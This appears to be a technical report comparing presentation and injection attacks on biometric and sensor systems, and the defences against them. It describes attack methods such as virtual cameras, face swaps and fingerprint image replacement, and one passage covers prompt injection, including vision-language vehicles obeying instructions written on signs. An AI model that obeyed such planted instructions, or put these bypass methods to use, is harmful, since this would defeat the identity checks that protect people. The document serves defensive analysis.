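| Source code control | Change the code of the learning algorithm |
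| Query access | Submit inputs and receive the model's outputs |

An adversarial example requires testing data control, which is the ability to change what the model receives. The stickers on the stop sign, the printed glasses and the pattern added to the data on the camera cable all require it too. But the attackers need very different access. Anyone can reach a road sign, while altering data on a cable requires owning the equipment or having a chance to tamper with it. The taxonomy groups these attackers together, although a security engineer would try to stop them at different points.

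One paragraph, headed "Physically realizable attacks", covers the physical route. It describes the glasses, the road-sign stickers and ShapeShifter, and notes the effects of distance, angle, light and camera quality. The paragraph appears among white-box evasion attacks, which alter the inputs of a model in use and rely on full knowledge of that model. This placement reflects the history, because researchers with such knowledge produced many of the early physical examples, but physical attacks don't require it, since an attacker who knows nothing about a model can still wear a mask.

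In its section on real incidents, NIST reports that the verification company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. The attempts included masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of other people. The taxonomy counts them all as evasion, although a mask must have been shown to a camera, while a deepfake could have been shown to a camera or injected directly into the video feed. The total does not show how many attempts used each route, so a benefits agency cannot use it to decide whether to spend money on better liveness checks or on securing the source of the video.

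NIST also describes a New Jersey man who used wigs "to evade the face recognition system". The details suggest that he is the man in MITRE's case. If so, "evade" is misleading, because the system correctly matched his face to his forged licences.

The defences NIST considers most promising against evasion all concern the model. In adversarial training, developers add correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. In randomised smoothing, the system classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. In formal verification, developers try to prove that no change below a certain size can alter the result. Even if one of these methods made a face-recognition model perfectly resistant to small changes, the model would still accept an injected, unaltered recording of the real customer.

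Neither catalogue has a separate category for attacks that bypass the sensor, and MITRE's entry for attacks that deceive the sensor is not clearly bounded. This is defensible, because NIST covers only attacks that exploit the way models learn from data and leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies. A virtual camera is arguably a platform attack. But a deepfake sent through a virtual camera needs both a weakness in the platform and a model that accepts the fake. If an organisation assigns these two problems to different teams, each team may consider the attack the other's job.

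### Logical and physical access in speech

Voice recognition researchers built the distinction into their experiments early on. ASVspoof is a series of public competitions in which teams try to tell genuine speech from false speech. ASV stands for automatic speaker verification, which means checking by voice that a speaker is who they claim to be. In the 2019 edition, the organisers divided the attacks into logical access, in which the audio goes straight into the verification system, and physical access, in which a loudspeaker plays it to a microphone. Logical access corresponds to what biometrics calls injection, and physical access to presentation.

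The organisers compare detectors by their equal error rate. Each detector has an adjustable threshold that sets how strict it is, and the equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of false recordings it accepts equals the share of genuine recordings it rejects. A lower rate is better, and random guessing gives 50%.

In 2019 the best teams had equal error rates of about 0.2% for logical access and 0.4% for physical access, but the organisers had made the physical recordings by simulating rooms, microphones and loudspeakers on a computer. For the 2021 edition they played recordings in real rooms, and the best equal error rate for physical access rose to about 24%. For logical access, where the audio now went through telephone and internet calls, the best rate was about 1.3%.

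The nearly twentyfold difference in scores could come from the route, the attack instrument or the training data, so it does not measure how much harder it is to detect a loudspeaker than injected speech. The teams had to train their detectors on the 2019 data, so their physical detectors learned from simulated rooms and were then tested on real ones. The instruments also differed: the logical recordings contained computer-generated speech and voices converted into other voices, while the physical ones contained replays of genuine speech. The fall does clearly show that success against a simulated physical attack is a poor guide to success against a real one, which agrees with the experience of road-sign attacks on commercial cars.

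The 2021 edition added a deepfake track for detecting fake speech in compressed audio, such as might circulate on social media, with no speaker verification involved. The best equal error rate on this track was about 16%. Nobody in that setting expects the audio to come from a live microphone, so there is no question of whether the attacker bypassed one.

The fifth edition, ASVspoof 5, which ran in 2024, dropped the division between logical and physical access. Teams in one track built standalone detectors of fake speech, and teams in the other built speaker-verification systems to withstand it. The organisers gathered speech from far more people in more varied surroundings, and included adversarial attacks for the first time. The change suits the growing problem of voice deepfakes online, but there was no track for speech replayed through a loudspeaker, so a good result is not evidence that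 a detector can recognise a recording played to a microphone.

### Words that change meaning between fields

Several common terms don't indicate the route an attack takes. "Spoofing" can mean any imitation of a person. Xu and colleagues call it a misconception that the word covers only physical presentation, and they also use it for injected fakes. In the speech competitions, it has always included both. Buyers of a product advertised as "anti-spoofing" therefore have to ask whether it protects against masks, injected video or both.

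"Replay" has the same problem. Kurakin and colleagues use "replay attack" for showing a camera an earlier picture of an authorised user, but in the biometric injection standards it means submitting a complete earlier recording as data. Xu and colleagues avoid the confusion by writing "physical replay" for a video shown on a tablet and "digital replay" for the same video inserted past the camera.

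Even "inject" sometimes describes a physical attack. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dot-patterned sticker on a camera lens as injecting a disturbance "on the optical path between the camera and the object". The sticker changes the light before it reaches the image chip, and the attacker never touches the data.

Control engineers, who design systems that measure and regulate machinery, use the term "deception attack". In an influential 2008 definition, Cárdenas, Amin and Sastry applied it to attacks in which a controller receives a false measurement or a machine receives a false command. For example, the controller might receive a different value from the one the sensor sent. The term usually refers to false data on the connection behind the sensor, though a newcomer might take it to mean deceiving the sensor itself.

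A well-known variety is "false data injection", which Liu, Ning and Reiter applied to electricity grids in 2009. A grid operator has many measurements *z* and estimates the state of the network *x* from them, using a known relationship *z* = *Hx* plus small errors. To catch bad data, the operator checks how far the measurements lie from what the estimate *x̂* predicts, which is the size of *z* − *Hx̂*. If an attacker who knows *H* adds *Hc* to the measurements, the estimate shifts by *c*, and the difference becomes

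(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

This is exactly the same as before, so the check detects nothing. Here "injection" means nearly the same as in biometrics, since the attacker replaces the sensors' readings.

Prompt injection differs from injection attacks that bypass a sensor. The attacker inserts an instruction among content, and the system may have no sensor. A large language model (LLM) reads and writes text, and a prompt is the text that tells it what to do. MITRE defines prompt injection as the use of malicious prompts to make an LLM act in unintended ways, often by getting it to ignore its original instructions. The attacker can type the prompt directly or hide it in material that the model will read later, such as a web page.

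Prompt injection can also arrive through a camera. Some robots and experimental vehicles use models that interpret pictures and text together, and such a model may obey an instruction written on a sign. When this happens, the sign is really there and the right camera has recorded it accurately, but the model has mistaken words in the scene for a command from the operator. *CHAI* (Burbano et al., 2025) tested this by placing misleading signs in view of simulated drones and cars and a real robotic vehicle.

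Although it is called an injection, a prompt written on a sign reaches the system through the camera, as a presentation attack does. An attacker could also use a virtual camera to add the words to the video, which would make the prompt injection an injection in the biometric sense too. Checking that the video came from a real camera would stop the virtual camera attack but not the sign.

The table translates the terms into the two routes.

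| Term | Field | Meaning | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital adversarial example | AI security | Data altered to make a model give the wrong output | Past the sensor, if the system relies on one |
| Physical adversarial example | AI security | An object altered for the same purpose, which a sensor then records | Through the sensor |
| Physical Environment Access | MITRE's ATLAS | Influence over a model through the place where its data originates | Mainly through the sensor, though the wording is broader |
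| Evasion | NIST's taxonomy | Any change to the inputs of a model in use that causes a wrong result | Either |
| Logical access | ASVspoof, 2019 and 2021 | Audio that goes straight into the system | Past the sensor |
| Physical access | ASVspoof, 2019 and 2021 | Audio that a loudspeaker plays to a microphone | Through the sensor |
| Spoofing | Face and voice recognition | Imitation of a person | Either |
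| Replay | Face and voice recognition | Reuse of an earlier recording | Either |
| Deception attack | Control engineering | False measurements or commands | Usually past the sensor |
| Prompt injection | Security of language models | Instructions that a model wrongly obeys | Either, or no sensor at all |

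## Cases that are hard to classify

Masks and injected files are easy to classify because a mask goes through the sensor and an injected file bypasses it. A false camera plugged into a laptop is harder to classify, as is a genuine camera that signs a picture it never took. People who disagree about such cases often agree on the facts but apply different criteria.

### Three criteria

One criterion is whether the attack enters before or after the sensing element, the part of a sensor that responds to light, sound or touch.

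Attacks can also be classified by whether the attacker falsifies the scene in front of the sensor, the sensor's reading of the scene, or the report of that reading that reaches the rest of the system. A mask falsifies the scene. A laser that makes a microphone register speech in a silent room falsifies the reading. A file that replaces a camera's picture falsifies the report, even if the camera's reading was accurate.

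The last criterion is which of two assumptions fails. The scene assumption is that what stood before the sensor is what it seems to be, and the source assumption is that the data came from that sensor in this session. The table applies all three criteria to nine cases.

| Case | Where the attack enters | What is false | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deepfake on a screen in front of a phone's camera | Before the sensor | Scene | Scene |
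| A video-game face shown to an age check | Before the sensor | Scene | Scene |
| A camera that signs its pictures photographs a screen | Before the sensor | Scene | Scene |
| A camera signs a picture it did not take | After the sensor | Report | Source |
| A false USB camera supplies old pictures | Where a sensor should be | Report | Source |
| Software swaps a face in live video | After the sensor | Part of the report | Source, in part |
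| A device replaces the images from a fingerprint reader | After the sensor | Report | Source |
| A false fingerprint reader announces a match | After the sensor | A decision, not a reading | Source |
| A sensor that someone altered before sale | Inside the sensor | Reading | Neither, on a narrow view of "source" |

### Real cameras pointed at screens

A deepfake played on a tablet in front of a phone's camera is a presentation attack by every criterion, even though software generated the face.

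The same trick works on cameras that attach a cryptographic signature to each photograph, which lets anyone check which camera took it and whether somebody has changed it since. In *Scoop*, Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2025) studied what they call a recapture attack, in which someone displays a fake picture on a screen and photographs it with a signing camera. The signature is valid because the camera did take the photograph.

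The researchers showed 43 people 16 photographs, half of real scenes and half of a television screen. The participants knew that some showed a screen, but they were right only 50.15% of the time, about as often as by guessing. People who don't suspect a recapture would probably do no better. The participants were all from one university and saw the pictures on a 14-inch laptop, so other viewers might do a little better.

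It is not obvious what is false in such a photograph, since there really was a television in front of the camera. Liu and colleagues point out that a photograph showing the television's edges misleads nobody, and that someone may photograph a televised event without meaning to deceive. Whether the photograph is false depends on what the viewer takes it to show. A bank's app settles in advance what the picture should show by asking for a living customer's face. A news photograph comes with no such request, so the same recapture could be an attack in one newspaper and an honest illustration in another.

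Depth measurements can often show that a signed photograph was taken of a screen, which the signature alone cannot show. Digital Camera World's *Thank you, Sony! Camera Verify combats fake photos with 3D image authentication* describes how Sony adds depth information to signed photographs for this purpose. Depth does not help if the genuine object is also flat. Liu and colleagues give the example of a doctored contract, which is flat whether it is on a screen or a desk.

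### A face that belongs to no applicant

In July 2025, on the first day of Britain's new online age checks, people discovered that a video game character could pass the check used by the chat service Discord. PC Gamer's *Brits can get around Discord's age verification* reports that the magazine's journalists succeeded with this trick, although the check asked the user to open and close their mouth. Cuthbertson also reported the trick in *The Independent*. According to Information Age, it did not fool another provider, Yoti, so it is evidence only against Discord's check.

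This is a presentation attack by all three criteria, but the vocabulary of biometric standards fits it badly. The user is neither an impostor nor a concealer, because an age check estimates an age from a face without identifying anyone or needing a stored reference. The character resembles the actor who played him, but the user was not claiming to be that actor.

It is also unclear whether the journalists carried out an attack. They were all adults, so the check reached the right result, although the face it assessed wasn't theirs. They circumvented Discord's policy if it requires users to show their own faces, but not if it only requires users to be adults. The definition of a presentation attack depends on an intention to interfere with the system's policy, so using the same picture can be an attack under one policy and not under another.

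### A genuine signature on a false picture

In late August 2025, Nikon released an update that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs under C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a picture came from. Nikon suspended the service about a week later, after a photographer, Adam Horshack, found that the camera would sign material it had not captured. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported that a user could combine signed and unsigned photographs in a single authenticated file. Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the signed image was an exact digital copy of the generated picture, not a photograph of a screen.

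The false picture entered after the sensor and replaced what the sensor had reported, so the case resembles injection, although no biometric system was involved. The assumption about the source is useful only if "source" means the sensor that captured the scene, not the device that signed the file. The file came from a genuine Nikon with a valid certificate, and its signature correctly identified the camera, but that camera's sensor never captured the pug.

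The same AI-generated picture can therefore acquire a genuine signature in two ways. Someone can photograph it on a screen, so that the camera captures a false scene, or exploit a flaw like Nikon's, which makes the picture's source false. Correcting the camera's software would prevent only the second. Nikon also revoked the certificates it had issued, but the available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default. PetaPixel explains that the false picture failed the check only when someone turned that step on.

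### False cameras and altered video

Windows Hello is Microsoft's system for logging in to a computer with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. *Bypassing Windows Hello Without Masks or Plastic Surgery* (Tsarfati, 2021) describes how researchers at the security company CyberArk got past its face recognition. They built a USB device that a laptop accepted as a camera, and used it to send the laptop infrared images of its owner captured earlier. An attacker must have both the laptop and a suitable image, and CyberArk had no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

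Biometric Update's *CyberArk Labs tests biometric presentation attacks against Windows Hello* (2021) calls these presentation attacks in its headline but writes of "injection" in the article. The attacker attaches a physical object to the laptop where a camera would go. The object replaces the sensor instead of being shown to it, and nothing in front of the object affects the pictures it sends. The headline is still understandable, since the attacker has to bring a physical object to the laptop.

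This attack is hard to classify by entry point because there is no sensing element for it to come before or after. It is clearer to classify by the assumption that failed, because the images showed the right person but came from the wrong source. Tsarfati locates the flaw in the use of outside data sources "as a root of trust", meaning something the rest of the system relies on without checking. Microsoft's fix fits that diagnosis because it restricts which camera can be used, regardless of the face shown. According to Microsoft's *KB5005478—Windows Hello CVE-2021-34466* (2021), the fix limits face login to trusted cameras, and for new users Windows trusts the camera they enrolled with.

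A live face swap is less clear-cut. *Virtual camera detection* distinguishes it from a simpler attack in which prepared pictures replace the camera altogether. In a live swap, a real camera films the attacker, and software replaces his face with the victim's before passing the video on. The sensor is working and supplies most of what the bank receives, including the room, the lighting and the movements of the attacker's head.

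A face swap applied to live video is an injection attack because it enters after the sensor. But the video did come from the right camera during the right session, so the bank's assumption about the source partly holds. To exclude the swap, the bank must also assume that nothing has altered the video except the processing it expects, such as the noise suppression and exposure correction that every phone performs. An honest customer who forgets to turn off a beauty filter breaks that assumption too.

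### What travels along the fingerprint reader's connection

In *BrutePrint*, Chen and He (2023) tested ten smartphones and, on all except the iPhones, replaced the images travelling from the fingerprint reader to the processor. As far as they knew, only Apple's phones encrypted these images or had the reader and processor verify each other. Replacing the images is an injection attack by every criterion, and Chen and He contrast it with presenting a fake finger.

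Replacing images was only half of their attack, however. They did not have the owner's fingerprint, so they had to submit many different prints until one happened to match. They estimate the chance of success after *t* seconds as

1 − (1 − *rF*)^(*nt*)

where *r* is the number of fingers the owner has enrolled, *F* is the rate at which the phone accepts a wrong finger, and *n* is the number of images submitted per second. If the owner has enrolled one finger and *F* is 1 in 50,000, the highest rate that Chen and He consider acceptable, five guesses succeed about 0.01% of the time, while 50,000 guesses succeed about 63% of the time. A limit on failed attempts would therefore defeat the attack almost completely, even if the attacker could replace every image. The researchers got round that limit by exploiting separate flaws in how phones handle failed attempts. Those flaws are neither presentation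 nor injection, so "injection attack" describes one step of what they did and not the whole.

In many laptops, the fingerprint reader compares the print with the stored reference on its own chip and sends the computer only the decision, not the fingerprint image. Dark Reading's *Researchers Undermine 'Windows Hello' on Lenovo, Dell, Surface Pro PCs* explains that this keeps fingerprint data off the computer but does not by itself stop a false reader from replacing the real one and reporting a match. Researchers at Blackwing Intelligence got past the fingerprint login on all three laptops they tried. Microsoft has a protocol for securing the connection between the reader and the computer, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it was switched off on two of the three.

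A false announcement of a match, like a false image, breaks the assumption about the source. But it does not meet the ISO/IEC definition of biometric data injection, because the attacker replaces no sample and the comparison has supposedly finished. On the nine-point figure of a biometric system, it belongs near the comparator or the decision. Two attackers could therefore interfere with what looks like the same connection and belong in different categories, so the entry point has to mean a stage of the processing rather than a place on the circuit board.

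### A sensor that was false from the start

Someone can alter a sensor before sale so that a later signal makes it misreport, as Wang and colleagues did in their SenTrojan experiments. The reading is false, but the scene is real and the data comes from the expected chip, so on a narrow view neither assumption fails. One could also argue that the source is false, because an altered sensor is no longer the one the buyer chose. The narrow view is more useful because a check of the chip's identity would find nothing wrong.

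The case falls between ISO/IEC's presentation attack standard, which excludes modified sensors, and its draft on injection, which concerns only the replacement of samples.

### Is every attack one or the other?

It is tempting to argue that the two categories must between them cover every attack on data from a sensor:

1. False input gets in either through the sensing element or after it.
2. If it gets in through the sensing element, the attack is a presentation attack.
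3. If it gets in after the sensing element, the attack is an injection attack.
4. So every such attack is one or the other.

The premise that every attack either bypasses the sensor or deceives it treats the sensor as a single point. Xiao and colleagues divide a modern sensor into the part that responds to the world, the circuits that amplify, filter and digitise its signal, the communication interface, and the power supply. Radio waves can enter at several of these places, and the researchers note that attackers have also used communication cables, which come after the sensing element. Such an attacker sends a physical signal and may have no access to the device's software. The premise holds if everyone agrees on a boundary, such as the conversion to digital data, but a different boundary would reclassify some attacks.

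The second premise is false. A laser can make a microphone register speech. This attack acts through the sensor, but the definition of a presentation attack excludes it because a beam of light is neither an artefact that copies a voice nor a human characteristic. Broadening "presentation" to include lasers, ultrasound and radio waves could save the argument, but a certificate for detecting presentation attacks would then imply protection against signals that no laboratory had tested.

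Stickers on a stop sign challenge the second premise in a different way. The sign and stickers are real, and the camera records them accurately, but the model that interprets the image makes a mistake. Xiao and colleagues exclude physical adversarial examples such as these from their review because they "do not exploit sensor vulnerabilities". Like presentation attacks, they reach the system through the sensor, but it is hard to call the scene false, except in the sense that somebody has tampered with it.

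An attacker can act after the sensor without replacing a sample, for instance by using a fingerprint reader that sends a false match result.

An attack can also belong to both categories. An attacker could film an accomplice in a silicone mask and inject the recording, so that the video neither comes from the phone's camera nor shows a real face. Either a detector that recognises silicone or a check on the video's source could stop this attack. An attacker could also hold a forged identity card up to the phone's real camera and then inject a video of the face. The first step is a presentation attack and the second is an injection attack, so the session as a whole belongs in both categories.

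Attacks that get a system to accept a false sample are better divided into three types than two: the attacker shows something false to a working capture device, makes the device misreport, or replaces its output with other data. This division doesn't cover attacks on the comparison, the decision or the stored references.

### Are deepfakes injection attacks?

A deepfake is not always an injection attack, because it can also reach the system through the lens, as when someone plays it on a tablet held up to a phone's camera. The classification depends on how the fake is delivered, not on the tool used to make it. The two are easiest to confuse in live face swaps, where one program may both alter the face and supply its output as if it were the camera.

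Not all injection attacks use deepfakes. CyberArk's researchers injected captured images of the laptop's real owner. A detector of synthetic faces would have found nothing synthetic in them, so a company relying on one to stop injection would still be vulnerable to that attack.

Knowing that a face is artificial is not enough to tell a presentation attack from an injection attack. 404 Media's *Free Tool Says it Can Bypass Discord's Age Verification Check* reports on a tool that offers users a computer-generated man in place of their own face. A user could show such a face to the camera or substitute it for the camera's output, and it would look much the same to the person who made it.

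Attackers who use deepfakes against remote identity checks may well inject them in most cases, since injection avoids the loss of quality that comes from filming a screen. Confirming this would require counts that record the instrument (such as a deepfake) separately from the route (injection or presentation to the camera).

### Does injection replace a captured sample?

Read literally, ISO/IEC's definition of an injection attack excludes a virtual camera on a computer that has no real one, because there is no captured sample to replace. The drafters cannot have intended this, since they list virtual cameras as a method of injection. The literal definition also includes a live face swap sent through a virtual camera, because a real camera has captured the attacker's face and the software has replaced that sample, but excludes a recording from last month sent through the same virtual camera.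 Both attacks use the same method and break the same assumption, so a laboratory would have no good reason to treat only one of them as injection.

The draft's broader definition of injection, which covers changes to the data source, includes the virtual camera. Used alone, this definition is too broad, because it also includes a sensor that someone altered before sale, even though no one replaces that sensor's output.

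A better solution is to define the attack by the sample the capture device should have supplied, whether or not it supplied one. ISO/IEC comes close to this elsewhere in the draft when it describes a replayed recording as a sample "that is not the expected sample". Under that wording, the false USB camera, the virtual camera and the live face swap count as injection, while the mask and the altered sensor do not. Because the document was a first working draft, the committee could still make the change.

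### Which criterion to use

The entry point is the best criterion for assigning tests because it determines what a laboratory has to set up, and the laboratory can identify it without knowing the attacker's aims or deciding what a picture is supposed to show. Testers need masks, screens and volunteers to hold objects up to a working sensor, whereas supplying data in the sensor's place requires control of the device and people who understand its software. The false USB camera belongs in the second group even though it is hardware. The false announcement of a match belongs in neither group, so a buyer who wants protection against it has to ask for an ordinary security evaluation of the reader and its connection.

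The failed assumption is a better guide to choosing defences than the entry point. Limiting Windows Hello to trusted cameras addresses a false source, but someone could still show one of those cameras a sufficiently good mask. Measuring depth addresses a false scene and would not repair a camera that signs whatever it receives. A recorded command played aloud and a command carried by a laser both reach a voice assistant through its microphone. Evidence that a person is speaking in the room would help against both, but a light-proof cover over the microphone would help only against the laser. To choose well, the designer also has to consider the third assumption, that the sensor's reading is correct.

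Knowing what the attacker falsified matters most after an attack has succeeded, because investigators can use it to work out where a true record might survive. If the report was false, the phone may still hold the camera's original picture. If the reading was false, investigators need a second sensor that observed the same scene. If the scene was false, every recording of it will contain the same deception, and they have to look for other evidence of what was in front of the camera, such as a witness or the mask itself.

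## What each kind of attack requires of a defence

A bank can check where a selfie video came from or what it shows, and many products do some of both. The two checks rely on different evidence, and a bank with a limited budget will want to know how far a strong check of one kind makes up for a weak one of the other.

### Why a valid signature does not rule out a mask

The strongest evidence of origin is a digital signature. The capture device holds a secret number, called a private key, and uses it to calculate a short code, the signature, from the video. Anyone with the matching public key can test whether the signature fits both the key and the video. If somebody changes a single pixel afterwards, the signature no longer fits. To rule out an old recording, the bank can send the device a random number at the start of the session and require it to sign the number and the video together.

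A valid signature is good evidence of where an image came from, but not of whether the scene in it is genuine. If a fraudster wears a silicone mask in front of a camera that signs its images, the signature will still be valid.

PAD has the opposite limit, because an unaltered recording of the real customer contains no signs of a presentation attack. If the bank receives the same file twice, once from the customer's camera and once from a fraudster who copied it, any test that examines only the file must give the same result both times.

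Xu and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 by showing three PAD models the same genuine photographs twice and counting the second showing as an attack. The models accepted between 93% and 99% of the replayed photographs. This result could have been predicted without the experiment, because a model that keeps no memory of earlier images accepts a replay exactly as often as it accepts the original. A model that turned away fewer genuine customers would therefore also turn away fewer recordings of them. A bank could keep a record of past submissions and reject exact repeats, but that would not catch a recording it had never received.

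Checks on origin and content therefore cannot replace each other, because even a perfect check on origin would accept the mask, and a perfect check on content would accept the recording.

### Why PAD still helps against injection

NIST accepts that PAD cannot establish where a video came from, but says it still gives "some protection" against injection. An attacker who gets a deepfake into the data path still needs it to pass as a living person in any PAD check the service runs. NIST adds that this will not stop every injection attack.

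Presentation attack detection (PAD) can stop some injected fakes, but channel checks, which examine how the data arrived, can't stop masks.

How much PAD helps depends heavily on which attacks it was trained to detect. Xu and colleagues trained a model on printed photographs and screens. It missed only 1.5% of such attacks in a test on similar data, but 91.7% of the deepfakes in one collection. When they tested a model trained on deepfakes against prints and screens, the average of its two error rates was 43%, where guessing gives 50%. A model trained on both kinds of attack still missed 99.8% of the deepfakes in a collection not used in its training.

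Those models are now old and examined single images, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products, but the cause of the results is more general. A printed photograph has the texture of paper, while a face swap may have a blurred edge where software joined two faces. A model that has learned to detect one of these signs will not necessarily detect the other.

NIST's argument is weakest against a replay, since the customer in it really was alive.

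### A hundred attacks

Some invented numbers show what each check contributes. Suppose fraudsters attack a bank 100 times, presenting something to the camera in 30 attempts and injecting data in the other 70. PAD stops 99% of the presented attacks. A channel check stops 90% of the injected ones, and content checks stop 60% of the injected videos that remain. The number of successful attacks is

30 × 0.01 + 70 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.3 + 2.8 = 3.1

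Without the channel check it is

30 × 0.01 + 70 × 0.40 = 0.3 + 28 = 28.3

| Defences in place | Presented attacks that succeed | Injected attacks that succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Channel check only | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| PAD and content checks only | 0.3 | 28 | 28.3 |
| All of them | 0.3 | 2.8 | 3.1 |

The bank in the third row could truthfully advertise that its PAD stops 99% of presentation attacks. Spending more on PAD to reach 99.9% would prevent about 0.25 more frauds, whereas adding the channel check would prevent about 25.

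The calculation assumes that content checks stop 60% of injected videos, whether or not those videos have got past a channel check. This is probably optimistic, because a fraudster who can evade the channel check may also be able to make or buy a better fake. If content checks stopped only 20% of the videos that got past the channel check, 5.6 injected attacks would succeed instead of 2.8, and the total number of successful attacks would be 5.9.

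It also assumes that attackers do not change their methods. At a bank with no channel check, they would soon switch from masks to injections. If all 100 attacks were injections, 40 would succeed at that bank, compared with 4 at a bank with both kinds of check.

### Checking how the data arrived

ISO/IEC divides defences in its draft standard into those against injection methods and those against injection instruments, and recommends using both. It lists four types of defence against methods:

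- Some checks look for changes to the device, such as an emulator, a phone whose owner has removed the built-in restrictions, or a proxy, which relays network traffic and can alter it on the way.
- Others look for the injection itself, for example by detecting a virtual camera.
- Measures such as attempt counters and deliberately unreadable program code slow the attacker down.
- Device authentication and secure messaging use cryptography to protect the sample between the capture device and the system that processes it.

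All of these defences are weaker when the attacker owns the device. Cryptography usually protects two honest parties from someone between them, but in remote account opening the suspected fraudster is one of the two parties. The private key is in his phone, and he decides what other software runs there.

The first two types are affected most, because the app has to inspect the attacker's device while running on it. If the app queries the operating system for signs of modification, a modified system can return a false answer. Xu and colleagues note that shielding, tamper-resistant hardware and supervision would help, but are often impossible with phones and computers owned by a potentially hostile user.

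Device attestation is the usual response. The manufacturer puts a private key in a protected chip, and even the phone's owner should not be able to extract it. The bank's server sends a random number, the chip signs a statement about the phone's hardware and software together with that number, and the server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. The owner can still modify the phone, but should not then be able to produce a signed statement that describes it as unmodified.

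This is a much better basis for trust than an app's own inspection, but a statement about the operating system does not necessarily cover the connection between the image chip and the processor. Someone who has opened the phone could substitute other pictures there. Chen and He's attack on fingerprint readers exploited the same kind of gap. Authenticating the sensor would close it. NIST recommends either measure.

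The bank also has to decide what to do with customers whose devices don't support attestation, such as old laptops. If it lets them through with weaker checks, fraudsters will use such devices to avoid the stronger ones.

Even perfect attestation would not end the fraud, because the attacker could point an attested phone at a tablet showing a deepfake. The bank would still be better off, because the attacker would have to switch from injection to a presentation attack with a screen, which PAD is good at detecting. This is perhaps the best practical reason to combine the two kinds of defence.

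### What it costs to detect a virtual camera

In December 2025, researchers at the company Verigram reported a method for detecting virtual cameras from within a web browser. Their paper, *Virtual camera detection*, is valuable because it gives error rates for a defence that the industry uses widely but rarely describes.

The method tests the camera's behaviour rather than the content of its picture. A web page sends the camera requests to change its picture height and frame rate, sometimes to values that no ordinary camera supports. For each request, the page records the requested value, the value the browser reports, the value that took effect, and how long the change took. A virtual camera is often faster than a physical one because it makes the change in software instead of reconfiguring hardware. It may also report a change that it has not made.

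The researchers illustrate this with two sessions on the same operating system and browser. For four of six requested heights, the real camera took more than 50 times as long to respond as the virtual one. For the other two, the times were similar. No single test separates the two kinds of camera reliably across all devices and browsers, so the researchers trained machine-learning models on the combined results.

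They did not use the camera's name, which was missing, disguised or unhelpful in about three quarters of the attack sessions. Some virtual cameras appeared as "front" or "back".

The data came from 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks. The attacks included still images, synthetic videos and live face swaps, all sent through virtual cameras. The researchers used 60% of the sessions to train the models, 20% to adjust them and 20% to test them. They then set the detector to three levels of strictness.

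| Attacks missed | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

The channel check in the example above, which catches 90% of attacks, uses the most lenient setting, which also rejects about one genuine customer in seven. The paper describes that as good usability, but few banks would agree if rejection meant losing the customer. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 sessions are virtual-camera attacks. The detector would flag 90 of the 100 attacks and about 1,445 of the 9,900 genuine sessions, or about 16 genuine sessions for every attack. A sensible bank would therefore use the flag to trigger another check, not to refuse an account. The researchers likewise suggest running the detector at a lenient setting as one layer among several.

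The result at the strictest setting is the least certain. A fifth of 2,812 attacks is about 562, and 0.1% of 562 is about half an attack, so the 91.7% figure depends on the one or two attacks that were hardest to detect. The result at the 1% setting depends on five or six.

The mix of devices may also have affected the results. Linux computers accounted for 225 attacks and 9 genuine sessions, while Android phones accounted for 1,066 attacks and more than 23,000 genuine sessions. A model could do fairly well by learning how cameras respond on Linux, without learning much about virtual cameras. The overall error rates do not show whether that happened.

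The study does not cover attackers who overwrite a real camera's pictures instead of using a virtual camera. An attacker could also falsify the responses to the tests, though the researchers think the effort would probably outweigh the benefit. That may be true while few services use such tests, but less so if many did, because one working method could then be used against many services. The researchers also report noticeably better results with a larger training set, so the method can achieve lower error rates than these.

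### Random instructions and prepared videos

The ISO/IEC draft lists two types of defence against the attack instrument. The first is to check the sample for flaws, such as an abnormal blur around the mouth or a cut between two pieces of speech. The second is challenge-response, where the service asks for something unpredictable and checks that the sample contains it. The draft calls challenge-response active when the user has to do something, such as turn their head or read out a code, and passive when the instruction goes to the camera.

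If an app asks users to turn left and right in a random order, there are only two possible orders, and an attacker can prepare a video of each. With five different actions there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. ISO/IEC considers that more than a hundred possible orders can prevent attacks prepared in advance. If there are *N* equally likely orders and the attacker has prepared videos of *k* of them, the chance that one fits is

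*k* / *N*

If the bank picks one of 100 orders at random, an attacker with one video has a 1% chance of success. The bank still needs to limit attempts, because an attacker who could keep trying, with a new random order each time, would have an even chance of succeeding within 69 attempts.

The protection can also be weaker than the number of orders suggests. An attacker with five short clips, one for each action, could join them in any of the 120 orders, at the risk of visible cuts. ISO/IEC suggests unusual requests, such as extreme angles of the face or invented words. These protect better against joined clips because the attacker is unlikely to find suitable ones in stolen material.

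A live face swap avoids this problem because the attacker does whatever the app asks. His chance of success does not depend on the number of possible orders, so raising that number from 100 to a million would make no difference.

Random instructions still help because they force the attacker to use a live fake, which usually has more flaws than a prepared one. Suppose a prepared video would pass the other checks 90% of the time and a live swap only 30%. Without random instructions, the attacker would use the prepared video and succeed 90% of the time. With 100 possible orders, that video would succeed only 0.9% of the time, so the attacker would switch to the live swap and succeed 30% of the time.

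ISO/IEC's draft requires the server to choose the order of the movements and recommends that it also check the result. The instructions must be encrypted in transit so that the attacker cannot learn them early. Otherwise the attacker can change the list of movements on the phone, as Wang, Luo and Lau did with some Android face-recognition kits.

### Using movement to expose a live face swap

If a live face swap can follow any instruction, checking that the user obeyed is of little use. The instruction may still help if the movement makes the swapping software produce visible errors. Firc, Drtil and colleagues tested this in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) with six volunteers, who each recorded six genuine sessions and 12 attacks. In the attacks, one of two publicly available programs swapped the volunteer's face live, and a virtual camera supplied the swapped video. In each session,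 the volunteer sat still for two seconds, then performed five to nine actions in random order.

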